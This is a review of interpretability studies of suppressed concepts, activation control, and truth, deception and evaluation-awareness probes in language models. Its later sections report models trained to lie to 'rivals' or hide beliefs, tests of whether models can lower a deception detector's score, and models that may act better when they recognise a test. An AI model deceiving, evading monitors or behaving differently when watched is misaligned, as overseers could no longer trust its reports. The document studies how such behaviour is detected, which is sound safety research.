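Last-token scores avoid averaging in the forbidden words, but they depend on word order. In the printed examples, the suppression prompt ends with "white bear" and the mention prompt ends with "in the description". Three layers into the model, the last token's activation may still draw mainly on the words just before it. This would explain why direct mention scored slightly below the absent condition at that layer, even though its prompt includes a request for a bear.

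The conclusion depends on the comparison. Suppression looks like persistence when compared with prompts that leave the concept out, because the concept remains detectable when the model obeys the prohibition. At layer 3, suppression scores 0.301 higher than direct mention, which looks like the rebound psychologists describe in people. In deeper layers, the last-token score drops for suppression prompts but stays high for direct mention, which looks like attenuation. Ramnauth and Scassellati say their experiments did not consistently support rebound. They favour ranking the scores, from highest to lowest, as mention, suppression, absent, with suppression much closer to mention.

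Even the attenuation may not be inhibition. The gap in the later layers could arise because a model told to mention a white bear prepares the words as its reply approaches. A neutral mention, such as a note that the request comes from the White Bear Hotel, would provide a control without prompting that preparation. If the score fell further after a prohibition than after the neutral mention, a lack of preparation would not fully explain the drop.

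The results for the replies also depend on the comparison. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how similar each reply was in meaning to the concept. Suppressed replies scored 0.012 higher than replies to absent prompts, which the researchers interpret as leakage of the forbidden concept. But they scored 0.0115 lower than replies written under an unrelated prohibition against mentioning flowers, so some of the "leakage" may come from adding any prohibition.

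The results may also overstate how well the suppression instruction worked. No suppressed reply in the results used a forbidden term, against 10% of replies to absent prompts, but the researchers excluded suppression runs that broke the rule. They count 375 suppressed replies and 408 replies to absent prompts. If all 33 missing replies broke the rule, about 8% of suppressed replies used a forbidden term.

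### Attention and the unrelated prohibition

An attention block contains many heads, each with its own pattern of weights on earlier tokens. Ramnauth and Scassellati expected the heads to give the forbidden words extra weight. On average they gave slightly less weight under direct suppression than under direct mention, about 0.010 against 0.012. (The text of the paper gives 0.001 for suppression, but the difference in its table implies 0.010.)

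The unrelated prohibition tests whether a change in attention is specific to the forbidden concept or would follow from any "do not mention" instruction. Average attention to the concept's words was 0.0009 higher under direct suppression than under unrelated suppression (p = .55). This comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, while the comparison with direct mention used 129. A prompt that forbids flowers will usually contain no words for the bear, which may be why so few pairs qualified. The 95% interval runs from −0.0016 to 0.0036, so the true difference could still be larger than the one between suppression and mention. The published tables of probe scores omit the unrelated prohibition, although it would be most useful there.

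Individual heads varied more. Head 4 of layer 14 had the largest increase, giving the concept's words 0.068 more weight under suppression than under mention. It also had the largest increase over the unrelated prohibition, 0.053. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret such heads as specialised circuitry for suppression.

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and choosing the most extreme ones after looking at all of them exaggerates their effects. The five heads listed for the comparison with unrelated suppression have p-values from 0.0044 to 0.016. If no head had a real effect, about 16 of the 1,024 would have a p-value of 0.016 or lower, so the list is weak evidence by itself. The differences from direct mention are too consistent to be chance, with p-values below 10⁻²¹, but they could reflect the different position and grammar of the concept's words in the two prompts. The same head leads both lists,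 but this is only partial confirmation because both comparisons use suppression prompts from the same set. Choosing heads on some concepts and measuring them on the others would give a fairer estimate.

### When the forbidden word is the natural answer

Strict inhibition requires a response that would otherwise have occurred. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this directly in Qwen2.5 7B. The model gave one-word answers to 2,500 questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with and without an instruction not to use the expected answer. The probability of "Paris" without the instruction, P₀, measures how strongly the model favoured that response. If P₁ is the probability with the instruction, P₀ − P₁ measures how much the instruction suppressed it.

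Among questions with P₀ of at least 0.8, the model obeyed the instruction on 465 and broke it on 438. The probability of the forbidden word fell by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed and 0.19 when it broke the instruction. Rana notes that part of this difference follows from the definition of failure, since the forbidden word is unlikely to appear if its probability is low.

Rana then estimated the word's probability at each layer by applying the model's output stage to that layer's activation. When the model avoided the word, the probability rose until about layer 25 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27) and then fell, whereas in failures it kept rising. The rise and fall resembles a prepared response that the model withdraws much more closely than anything in the white-bear probe scores does.

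To test the timing, Rana replaced the activation at the answer position with the one from the run without the instruction. Doing this after the last layer raised the word's probability in successes by 0.38. This must be the full effect of the instruction in that sample, because the replacement reproduces the answer from the run without the instruction. Doing it after layer 25 or earlier raised the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers must therefore have reapplied most of the suppression, presumably using information about the instruction from earlier tokens.

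This is good evidence that something late in the model lowers the probability of a word it would otherwise have produced, but it may not be a dedicated stopping process. The model still had to give some answer, so a rise in another answer's probability could have lowered the forbidden word's. The experiment had no condition that forbade an unrelated word. The study also covers only one model and one-word answers.

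Rana's attention results show why a signature of failure also needs checking in successes. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't distinguish the two. The first version of the paper had classified failures without measuring how often their signatures occurred in successes. A better signature is that the instruction raised the word's probability, which happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

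### Rebound under load

Psychologists find that people fail to suppress thoughts more often under mental load, usually from a second task. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS 20B. After an instruction such as "Do not mention the Eiffel", they inserted up to 1,024 tokens of filler and measured the forbidden word's probability. The filler was text related to the topic, grammatical text with little content, or repetition of the surrounding text.

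They defined load as the length of the filler, ranked within each model, and computed rebound in bits:

rebound = log₂ p(word at this load) − average log₂ p(word at the highest 5% of loads).

If the probability is 1 in 1,000 right after the instruction and averages 1 in 4,000 with the longest filler, the rebound is 2 bits. Mann and colleagues found rebound immediately after the instruction in most models. The rebound was strongest with related filler and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS 20B showed little or negative rebound.

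A positive value doesn't show that the prohibition backfired, because language models often make a word more probable soon after it has appeared, and the baseline comes from prompts where the word is up to a thousand tokens away. A prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, such as "We visited the Eiffel", might produce the same curve. Mann and colleagues' neutral prompts of the same length don't test this, because they omit the forbidden word along with the instruction. They report in the abstract that rebound intensifies with longer filler, but this score averages zero at the highest loads by construction.

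Adding load changed several things besides distraction. Longer filler makes the prompt longer and moves the instruction farther from the point of measurement. Related filler keeps the text on Paris, which can make "Eiffel" likely even without a prohibition. And while human experiments add load by giving people a second task, the filler gives the model nothing else to do. The results show that the type and amount of text after a prohibition matter, but they don't show that load causes the effect.

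Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads one at a time. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the forbidden word, those in layers 8 to 16 had mixed effects, and those from layer 20 on had small effects. The strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17, and 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. These results may be compatible with Rana's finding that the last layers matter most. Rana found that swapping any one layer's attention output had little effect, and that in the late layers, successes and failures differed more in the feed-forward blocks, which a test of attention heads would miss.

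### Thinking about bread while copying a sentence

When a model writes freely, its activations may only reflect what it is writing. A description containing a bear, for example, will produce bear-related activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) kept the output constant by asking Claude models to copy a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and then compared the activations on the copied sentence with a vector for that word. Both prompts contain "aquariums" and both replies are the same, so neither the mention of the word in the prompt nor the text of the reply can explain a difference in activations.

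All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above baseline when told not to. The baseline used vectors for other words that the prompt didn't contain, so the remaining representation could be left over from reading "aquariums". Lindsey also tried statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and their negations, and the gap was much smaller or absent. The gap therefore depends on the instruction and not just on whether the wording is positive or negative.

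Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 25 open models of 4 to 744 billion parameters, using 50 sentences and ten concepts such as bread. They scored only the tokens of the copied sentence and compared each instruction with a prompt without one. They report most effects as d′, here the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation across sentences without the instruction.

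| Instruction while copying | Measure | Range across the 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | d′ above baseline | 0.74 to 16.06 |
| Do not think about it | d′ below baseline | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Rank correlation with the requested level | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Think about it only at the start, middle or end | d′ for concentration in the right part | −0.22 to 6.77 |
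| Think about it only at a certain layer | d′ for concentration at that layer | −0.035 to 0.054 |

Most models can strengthen a concept on request and adjust its level, but they can't confine it to a chosen layer. The figures for "do not think" are close to zero, and each comes from the layer where that model did best, so small positive values would be expected even without real suppression. Control didn't improve with model size, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest combined score.

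A concept can be easy to detect where the prompt names it and nearly undetectable while the model writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati, whose main model is also Llama 3.1 8B, found that their probe scored 0.883 on the concept's tokens in the prompt under suppression and 0.073 without the concept. Kowalski and colleagues found that the concept had returned to baseline or slightly below it on the copied sentence (d′ 0.43), compared with 13.96 above baseline for "think". The tasks and concepts also differ, so where the concept was measured may not explain the whole contrast.

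Whether "do not think" appears to leave a white-bear trace also depends on the measure. Lindsey used the cosine, while Kowalski and colleagues multiplied it by the length of the activation vector. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, "do not think" left the cosine above baseline but shortened the vector, so the product was close to baseline.

A model copying a sentence about a crowded bus also has no reason to write or represent "bread", so there is probably little to inhibit. A return to baseline therefore shows that the prompt had little lasting effect, not that the model stopped a response. To show active suppression, an experiment would need a condition that strengthens the representation of the concept by itself, and evidence that adding the instruction weakens it.

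### Learning control from a score

In the copying experiments, the prompt names the concept. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether models could learn to control a direction from examples, much as people in neurofeedback experiments learn to change a signal from their own brains. The researchers labelled sentences by the model's activation along a direction, such as one separating moral from immoral behavior, then showed the model these examples and asked for a new sentence that matched a given label. The activations moved as requested, and more examples strengthened the effect.

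A model could succeed at this by writing about helping someone, without any access to its own activations. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) therefore had four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with only an unexplained score to maximise. In some sessions a positive reading on a sentiment probe raised the score, in others a negative reading did, and in others the score was random. At the middle layer, the sentiment reading rose in all three conditions. Without the reversed and random scores, that drift would have looked like successful control. Some comparisons were statistically significant, but the effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

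*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested Ji-An and colleagues' free-writing approach with an added control in which a different model wrote the sentences. Some models moved their own scores by up to 24 points, on a scale where 100 points spans nearly the whole range for ordinary sentences. Other models of similar ability moved the same scores by about as much, so the experiment gives no evidence that models benefited from access to their own activations. When the sentence was fixed, three of ten models still showed a difference of 0.4 to 1.8 points between instructions to raise the score and instructions to lower it.

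Baldelli and colleagues then used sentences that safety probes, such as a deception detector, would flag, and asked eight models to raise or lower the probe's score. One model raised the score slightly when it wrote no reasoning first, but no model lowered it as instructed on average across the probes. As in the copying experiments, the models were better at strengthening a representation than at weakening it.

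## Truth and deception probes: the facts, the expected answer or the instruction

Researchers train truth probes to tell whether a statement is true, and deception probes to tell whether a model is lying. Either could serve as a lie detector, since a model that states a falsehood may still represent the truth in its activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make a truth probe score below chance on a model trained to deceive, even when the truth is easy to decode. Such a score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

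### An ally and a rival

Jayabahu's experiments use a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value.

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial. Because of this aliasing, "truth" and "prescribed answer" are equally good labels for a probe trained only on those trials.

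In the simplest version of the game, the model answers with the digit itself, so the symbol it is about to write is a third matching label. To separate the symbol from its meaning, Jayabahu gave each trial a new answer code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1. The letter for each value then varies between trials, so a probe can't recover the bit from the letter alone. The randomised codes don't separate the true bit from the prescribed answer on ally trials, because the model should still tell an ally the truth in whatever code applies.

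### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

Suppose we test an ally-trained probe on rival trials. Let s₁ be its score on a random trial with a true bit of 1, and s₀ its score on a random trial with a true bit of 0. The AUROC for the true bit is P(s₁ > s₀), counting ties as one half. The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so

AUROC(answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) = 1 − P(s₁ > s₀) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

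A probe that scores 0.2 as a truth detector must therefore score 0.8 as a detector of the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, for any model and layer.

The additive example from earlier shows when the probe will rank rival trials in reverse. Let t be the vector that a true bit of 1 adds to the activation, and a the vector that an answer of 1 adds. On ally trials the two always appear together, so the difference in means is w = t + a. On rival trials, changing the true bit from 0 to 1 changes the answer from 1 to 0. The activation moves by t − a, and the score by

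(t + a)·(t − a) = |t|² − |a|².

The probe ranks rival trials correctly if t is longer than a, and in reverse if a is longer. Training on equal numbers of ally and rival trials, labelled with the true bit, removes a from the contrast and leaves w = t. Jayabahu used logistic regression, which may not give exactly these directions, but the results seem to roughly match the algebra.

### Training on both kinds of trial

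For the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma 2 9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The trained model answered falsely on every rival trial. The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its one-letter answer. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, across three separately trained copies of the model. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations.

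The pattern recurred in other models, with two informative exceptions in the last rows of the table.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained AUROC | Mixed-trained AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for deceiving | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rewarded for deceiving | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
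| Llama 3.1 8B, same value to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, same value to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models learned to give rivals a constant value, which is false about half the time because the bit is random. The code changed on every trial, so their use of letters looked normal. Jayabahu found the problem by splitting the answers by the true bit. The Llama model always told rivals the truth when the bit was 1 and never did when it was 0.

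In the last two models, the prescribed answer still varies, but the model's answer to rivals does not. If *a* represents the answer the model is about to give, then changing the true bit moves the activation by *t* alone, and the ally-trained probe should rank rival trials correctly, as it did. This suggests that the inverted probes track the answer the model is preparing rather than the prescribed one, although a model that never learned the game may not represent the prescribed answer at all. Jayabahu notes that scoring the same probe against both labels, on trials where the model errs, could separate these two possibilities, but does not report that comparison.

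The differences between layers fit the same explanation. Where Jayabahu plots layer-by-layer results for models with inverted probes, the ally-trained probe also reached an AUROC of 1.000 at earlier layers. In one of the Gemma copies, which has 42 layers, it dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. Layers closer to the output may represent the coming answer more strongly.

Besides changing how the labels were paired, mixed training used 700 examples, while ally training used about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare sets of equal size. More ally trials could not have separated the two labels, but they might have changed which direction the training found, so the whole gain can't be attributed to separating the labels. Mixed training also needs rival trials labelled with the truth, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

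### A bit the model must work out

Because the system prompt states the bit, a probe with perfect accuracy might be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model must infer the bit. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and defines the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. Other prompts reverse the rule or swap the numbers, so neither the rule nor the position of the larger number is enough to determine the bit.

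In a Gemma 2 9B model instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed-trained probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe was already perfect at layer 4. The later rise when the model had to infer the bit is good evidence that the probe does not copy a token from the prompt. But this model played poorly. It deceived rivals on 54.5% of trials in one run and answered allies correctly on 73.3%, and the ally-trained probes had AUROCs between 0.374 and 0.551. Three attempts to teach models the inferred version by reinforcement learning failed. The contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 therefore applies only when the prompt states the bit.

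A decodable bit may also have little influence on the answer. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the mixed-trained direction at various strengths made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In the instructed model, when the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% under steering at layer 32 with the mixed-trained direction, and from 16% to 93% with the ally-trained direction. The mixed-trained direction detected the truth better but changed the model's answers less, as one might expect if the ally-trained direction contains more of the prepared answer.

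### Refitting the probe for each prompt

One way to measure how a prompt affects a model's representation of truth is to train a new probe for each prompt and compare the AUROCs. Jayabahu tried this on an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B with 15 instructions for dealing with rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a strict order to lie. One instruction served as the reference. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on ally trials under that instruction with a frozen probe trained once on ally trials under the reference instruction.

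| | Probe refitted for each prompt | One frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Range of rival AUROCs | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.875 to 1.000 |
| Prompt with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |
| Accuracy on held-out ally trials, same prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The frozen probe shows no reversal in the model's representation of truth, although the refitted probes alone would suggest that some prompts cause one. For the prompt with the largest gap between the two probes, both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation could not have revealed the disagreement. The model's behavior doesn't explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores. Two prompts produced nearly equal rates of false answers to rivals, 80.3% and 80.5%, yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

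A frozen probe can still mislead. When Jayabahu applied mixed-trained directions from the stated-bit game to the inferred-bit game, the AUROC in one Gemma model fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The information was present, but the old direction did not decode it correctly. The frozen probe in the table was also trained only on ally trials, so its training data did not guarantee that it would track the truth. Jayabahu recommends reporting both refitted probes, which test whether the information is decodable, and frozen probes, which test whether a particular direction still decodes it.

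### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Truth can correlate with several other things, including the prescribed answer. An ordinary chat model usually assigns higher probability to true replies than to false ones, and a model asked for a fact follows the instruction by giving a true reply. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three test sets in which truth and such a confound always have opposite values.

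| Confound | Example | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier rounds of a quiz award points for wrong answers, and most of the answers shown are wrong | Improbable | Probable |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so | "42" contradicts Nora | "13" agrees with her |
| Instruction compliance | The model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets | "(13)" breaks the rule | "[11]" follows it |

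A fourth test used 15 personas that deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each model answered the same questions as a normal assistant and in character. An answer counted as true if it agreed with what the model consistently says as an assistant, so a flat-earther's sincere claim counted as false. In the first version, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the persona prompt. The true answer was then out of character, so it also went against the instruction and was less probable than the false one.

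The researchers tested eight probes from earlier work, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. The table gives some of the probes' AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Personas, own prompts | Personas, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
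| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row is a chat version of an established truth probe based on work by Marks, Tegmark, Bürger and others. It handles improbable true answers but scores 0.105 on the compliance set, so it nearly always ranks a false answer in the right brackets above a true answer in the wrong ones. In Llama, all but one of the other earlier probes also score below chance on that set. The exception, which contrasts the replies "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?", scores 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief. When the true and false persona answers each follow their own prompt, it mostly ranks the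 false ones higher.

von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on the same kinds of statement as the established one and added forced-opposite questions. In these, the system prompt demands a fixed answer such as "No", and the question is one whose correct answer is "Yes", such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both answers, with "Yes" labelled as honest although it disobeys the instruction and is very improbable. In an ablation of the training data, adding these questions on the same two topics as before raised the compliance AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-prompt persona score from 0.885 to 0.975.

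A probe could get a perfect score on the compliance set by detecting disobedience instead of truth, because the training data directly opposed truth to compliance and likelihood. However, the new probe still scored 0.978 when the researchers put the persona answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where telling the truth and obeying coincide. This is evidence against the disobedience explanation.

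Results in two other models show that these three confounds do not explain all of the probes' failures. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three confound sets but only 0.171 on the personas with a shared prompt, so something else must have reversed its ranking. The new probe scored 0.988 on that test in Gemma 4 and 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B, where the probe trained on true and false replies did slightly better (0.934). In Gemma 3, the new probe scored lowest on a wizard from the Harry Potter books (0.693). von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may not separate facts about the real world from facts about fictional worlds covered extensively in their training data.

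### Instruction or intent

The probe in the second row of that table comes from a popular method for detecting deception. A researcher gives a model two system prompts, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researcher then supplies the same prewritten reply under both prompts, so a probe trained to separate the two conditions can't use the reply's text. It could learn either the instruction or an intention that the instruction creates.

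Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes detect intent. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the facts in the replies, the tokens and the layer. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the facts and 2.7% for the layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect intent because changing the prompt alters the kind of deceptive intent, while changing the facts alters only the content of a reply.

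The figure shows that the facts matter little. But a new system prompt changes the words and meaning of the instruction as well as any intention it produces, and a probe that read only the instruction would be just as sensitive to the change. Natarajan and colleagues wrote two kinds of prompt that could help distinguish these explanations. Some describe particular types of deception, such as concealment or a hoax, and others only rephrase the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. If rephrasing changed the probe's performance as much as changing the type of deception did, the intent explanation would lose most of its support.

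Their strongest evidence comes from matching probes to types of deception. They created a test set for each of 16 types, and the matching probe ranked among the top three on 8 of them and beat the standard probe on 12. The test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts, so the probes respond to more than particular words. But the test prompts also told the model whether to engage in that type of deception, so a probe that detected the meaning of the instruction could do well without detecting an intention.

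One failure of the standard probe seems to involve compliance with instructions. The system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When a customer asked whether Boeing knew about a software fault before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honesty as deception when the role calls for a lie. von Klinski and colleagues' compliance set shows the same tendency in Llama, where the probe trained on instructions usually gave a higher score to the false answer that followed the rule.

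Jayabahu tested more directly whether such probes can detect the instruction. The researcher instructed the model to be honest or to deceive, then inserted replies that stated no value for the bit, so no reply was a lie. The probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and new wordings. A high score on this contrast therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies. The probes could still be detecting intent, since the model might have been ready to lie before the researcher supplied its reply.

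The probes also detected different things at different depths. Four of Jayabahu's five pairs of instructions used opposites such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the fifth avoided them. At layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, probes trained on any one of the four pairs had an average AUROC of 0.948 on the other three, but 0.497, about chance, on the fifth. At layers 24 and 32, probes trained on any four of the five pairs scored at least 0.974 on the remaining one. The early probes rely on vocabulary, while the later ones detect something that the instructions have in common, which could be their meaning or the intention they produce.

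### When the instruction and the lie come apart

To decide between the two readings, a researcher needs cases in which the instruction and the intention disagree.

| Case | Deception score if the probe reads the instruction | Deception score if it reads an intention to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, and lies | High | High |
| Told to lie, but chooses to tell the truth | High | Low |
| Told to be honest, but chooses to lie | Low | High |
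| Given no instruction, lies because of its training | Low | High |

Obedient models supply almost no cases of the second and third kinds. If a model lies at a rate d₀ under the honest instruction and d₁ under the deceptive one, and each covers half the trials, then the instruction label and the lying label agree at a rate of

½[(1 − d₀) + d₁].

In one of Jayabahu's Gemma experiments, d₀ was 0.11 and d₁ was 0.87, giving 88% agreement. If a model always obeys, agreement is 100%, and no amount of data from that setup can separate the labels. Even if a model obeys the deceptive instruction 95% of the time, collecting 25 disobedient answers takes about 500 trials. Qwen2.5 14B obeyed on all 1,490 trials, so Jayabahu could not run the test on it.

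For Gemma, Jayabahu looked only at rival trials with a deceptive instruction and asked whether the probe scored lies higher than truthful answers. A probe for intent should do so consistently. On 238 false and 52 truthful answers, the AUROC was 0.705 at layer 8 and 0.365 at the final layer. Testing on one wording at a time gave final-layer AUROCs of 0.607 for one and 0.080 for another. These results are evidence against the claim that the probe tracks who is lying, but they aren't conclusive. The two wordings required separately trained probes, and some truthful answers may have been mistakes, since the model also answered falsely on 11% of rival trials when told to be honest. A better test would score many wordings with a single frozen probe and first check that the model can play the game without errors.

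The last case in the table is models that lie without being instructed to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide behaviors or beliefs, such as an assumption about the user's gender. They chose models that reason in writing before answering, so they could check that a model acknowledged the belief in its reasoning and then denied it in its reply. They argue that without this check, a model may just have learned to repeat a falsehood, which would not be lying.

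Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors: an instruction-pair probe, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, their own "Did you lie?" probe, and a language model that judges the written reasoning. All four did well on lies told under instruction. On the models trained to lie, the two earlier detectors fell to balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.65. The judge scored 0.82, partly because they had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

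We would expect this drop if the instruction-pair probe detected instructions. But the classifier, which doesn't use activations, dropped as well, so trained lies may be harder to detect in general. The drop therefore doesn't settle whether the probe measures instructions or intent. The most convincing evidence for intent would be a frozen probe that detects belief-checked lies told without an instruction to lie and gives low scores to truthful answers given despite one.

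### Knowing the answer and playing a role

Some lies can't be identified from their wording. For example, a model's reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model does know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied such denials in *The Geometry of Lies*, using two kinds of direction. A persona direction is the difference between a model's average activations while playing deceptive and honest characters. Their knowledge direction contrasts 60 questions that the model can answer with 60 that nobody can answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials after both sets of questions, so the direction can't reflect the reply.

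They tested both on part of Liars' Bench, a collection of model-written lies, in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials, so checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. A persona direction built from characters who hide what they know also detected the denial, since it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials but none of the honest claims to know.

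The researchers therefore compared lies and honest denials with the same wording. They also scored 1,000 random directions, because lies and honest denials answer different questions and even a random direction can reflect some of that difference. The last column of the table gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of the random directions exceeded.

| Model | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper limit |
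|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

In Llama, an AUROC of 0.72 is within the range of random directions, even though it is above the chance level of 0.5. The knowledge direction scores clearly above the random range in Llama and Mistral and narrowly above it in Qwen. It does not score above that range in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies and the replies shared an opening sentence instead of their whole text.

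Al Zami and colleagues also tested models trained to conceal the user's gender. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 in Llama, just above the random limit of 0.824, but only 0.440 in Mistral, below the limit of 0.765. Adding it to a persona direction did not clearly change Llama's average over five kinds of lie (0.906 against 0.899). A denial is a lie only if the model knows the answer, but detecting that knowledge adds little when the persona direction already separates the replies.

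"Knowledge" is also an uncertain label, because the direction may partly reflect the kind of question. A classifier that saw only the text could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. With a second set of more closely matched questions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86% and the direction was almost the same, which is only partly reassuring. Teaching a model the answers to some of the unanswerable questions would be a stronger test, because the question and the denial would stay the same while the model's knowledge changed.

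## Evaluation-awareness probes and the layout of the prompt

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). A model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than with users. Asking the model whether a prompt looks like a test is unreliable, because the question itself suggests that it is one. A probe avoids this problem, but tests and ordinary requests usually differ in layout as well as purpose. Benchmark questions often have lettered options or a fixed template, while people write to chatbots in free form, so an "evaluation awareness" probe may be detecting the layout.

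### Building and checking the 2025 probes

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They built their preferred probe from 203 questions about whether the model was being evaluated, each with the options "Yes" and "No". They recorded the activation at the answer letter and subtracted the average for answers that meant deployment from the average for answers that meant testing. Both answers followed the same question, and the letters A and B were equally common, so neither layout nor letter could separate the two sets.

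The test prompts introduced a difference in layout. The researchers scored each new prompt by projecting every token's activation onto the direction and averaging the results. They tested this on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, the evaluation prompts in this set are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests.

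| Score | AUROC on the 400 prompts |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on questions about being tested | 0.816 |
| Probe trained on true/false questions about facts | 0.795 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the last three rows that the probe learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. The second row weakens that conclusion. A probe trained on questions such as whether cells are "the complex units of life" did almost as well, although its training examples had nothing to do with being tested.

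The average score of random directions is also a weak baseline. It is about 0.5 even if many of them separate the prompts well, because about half rank the prompts in reverse. The range of their scores is the better benchmark, as in Al Zami and colleagues' tests. The trained probe also had an advantage because the researchers chose its layer from 80 candidates using these same prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* measures how far scores fall above or below 0.5, and finds that directions with no information about evaluation reproduce a substantial fraction of published scores on these prompts.

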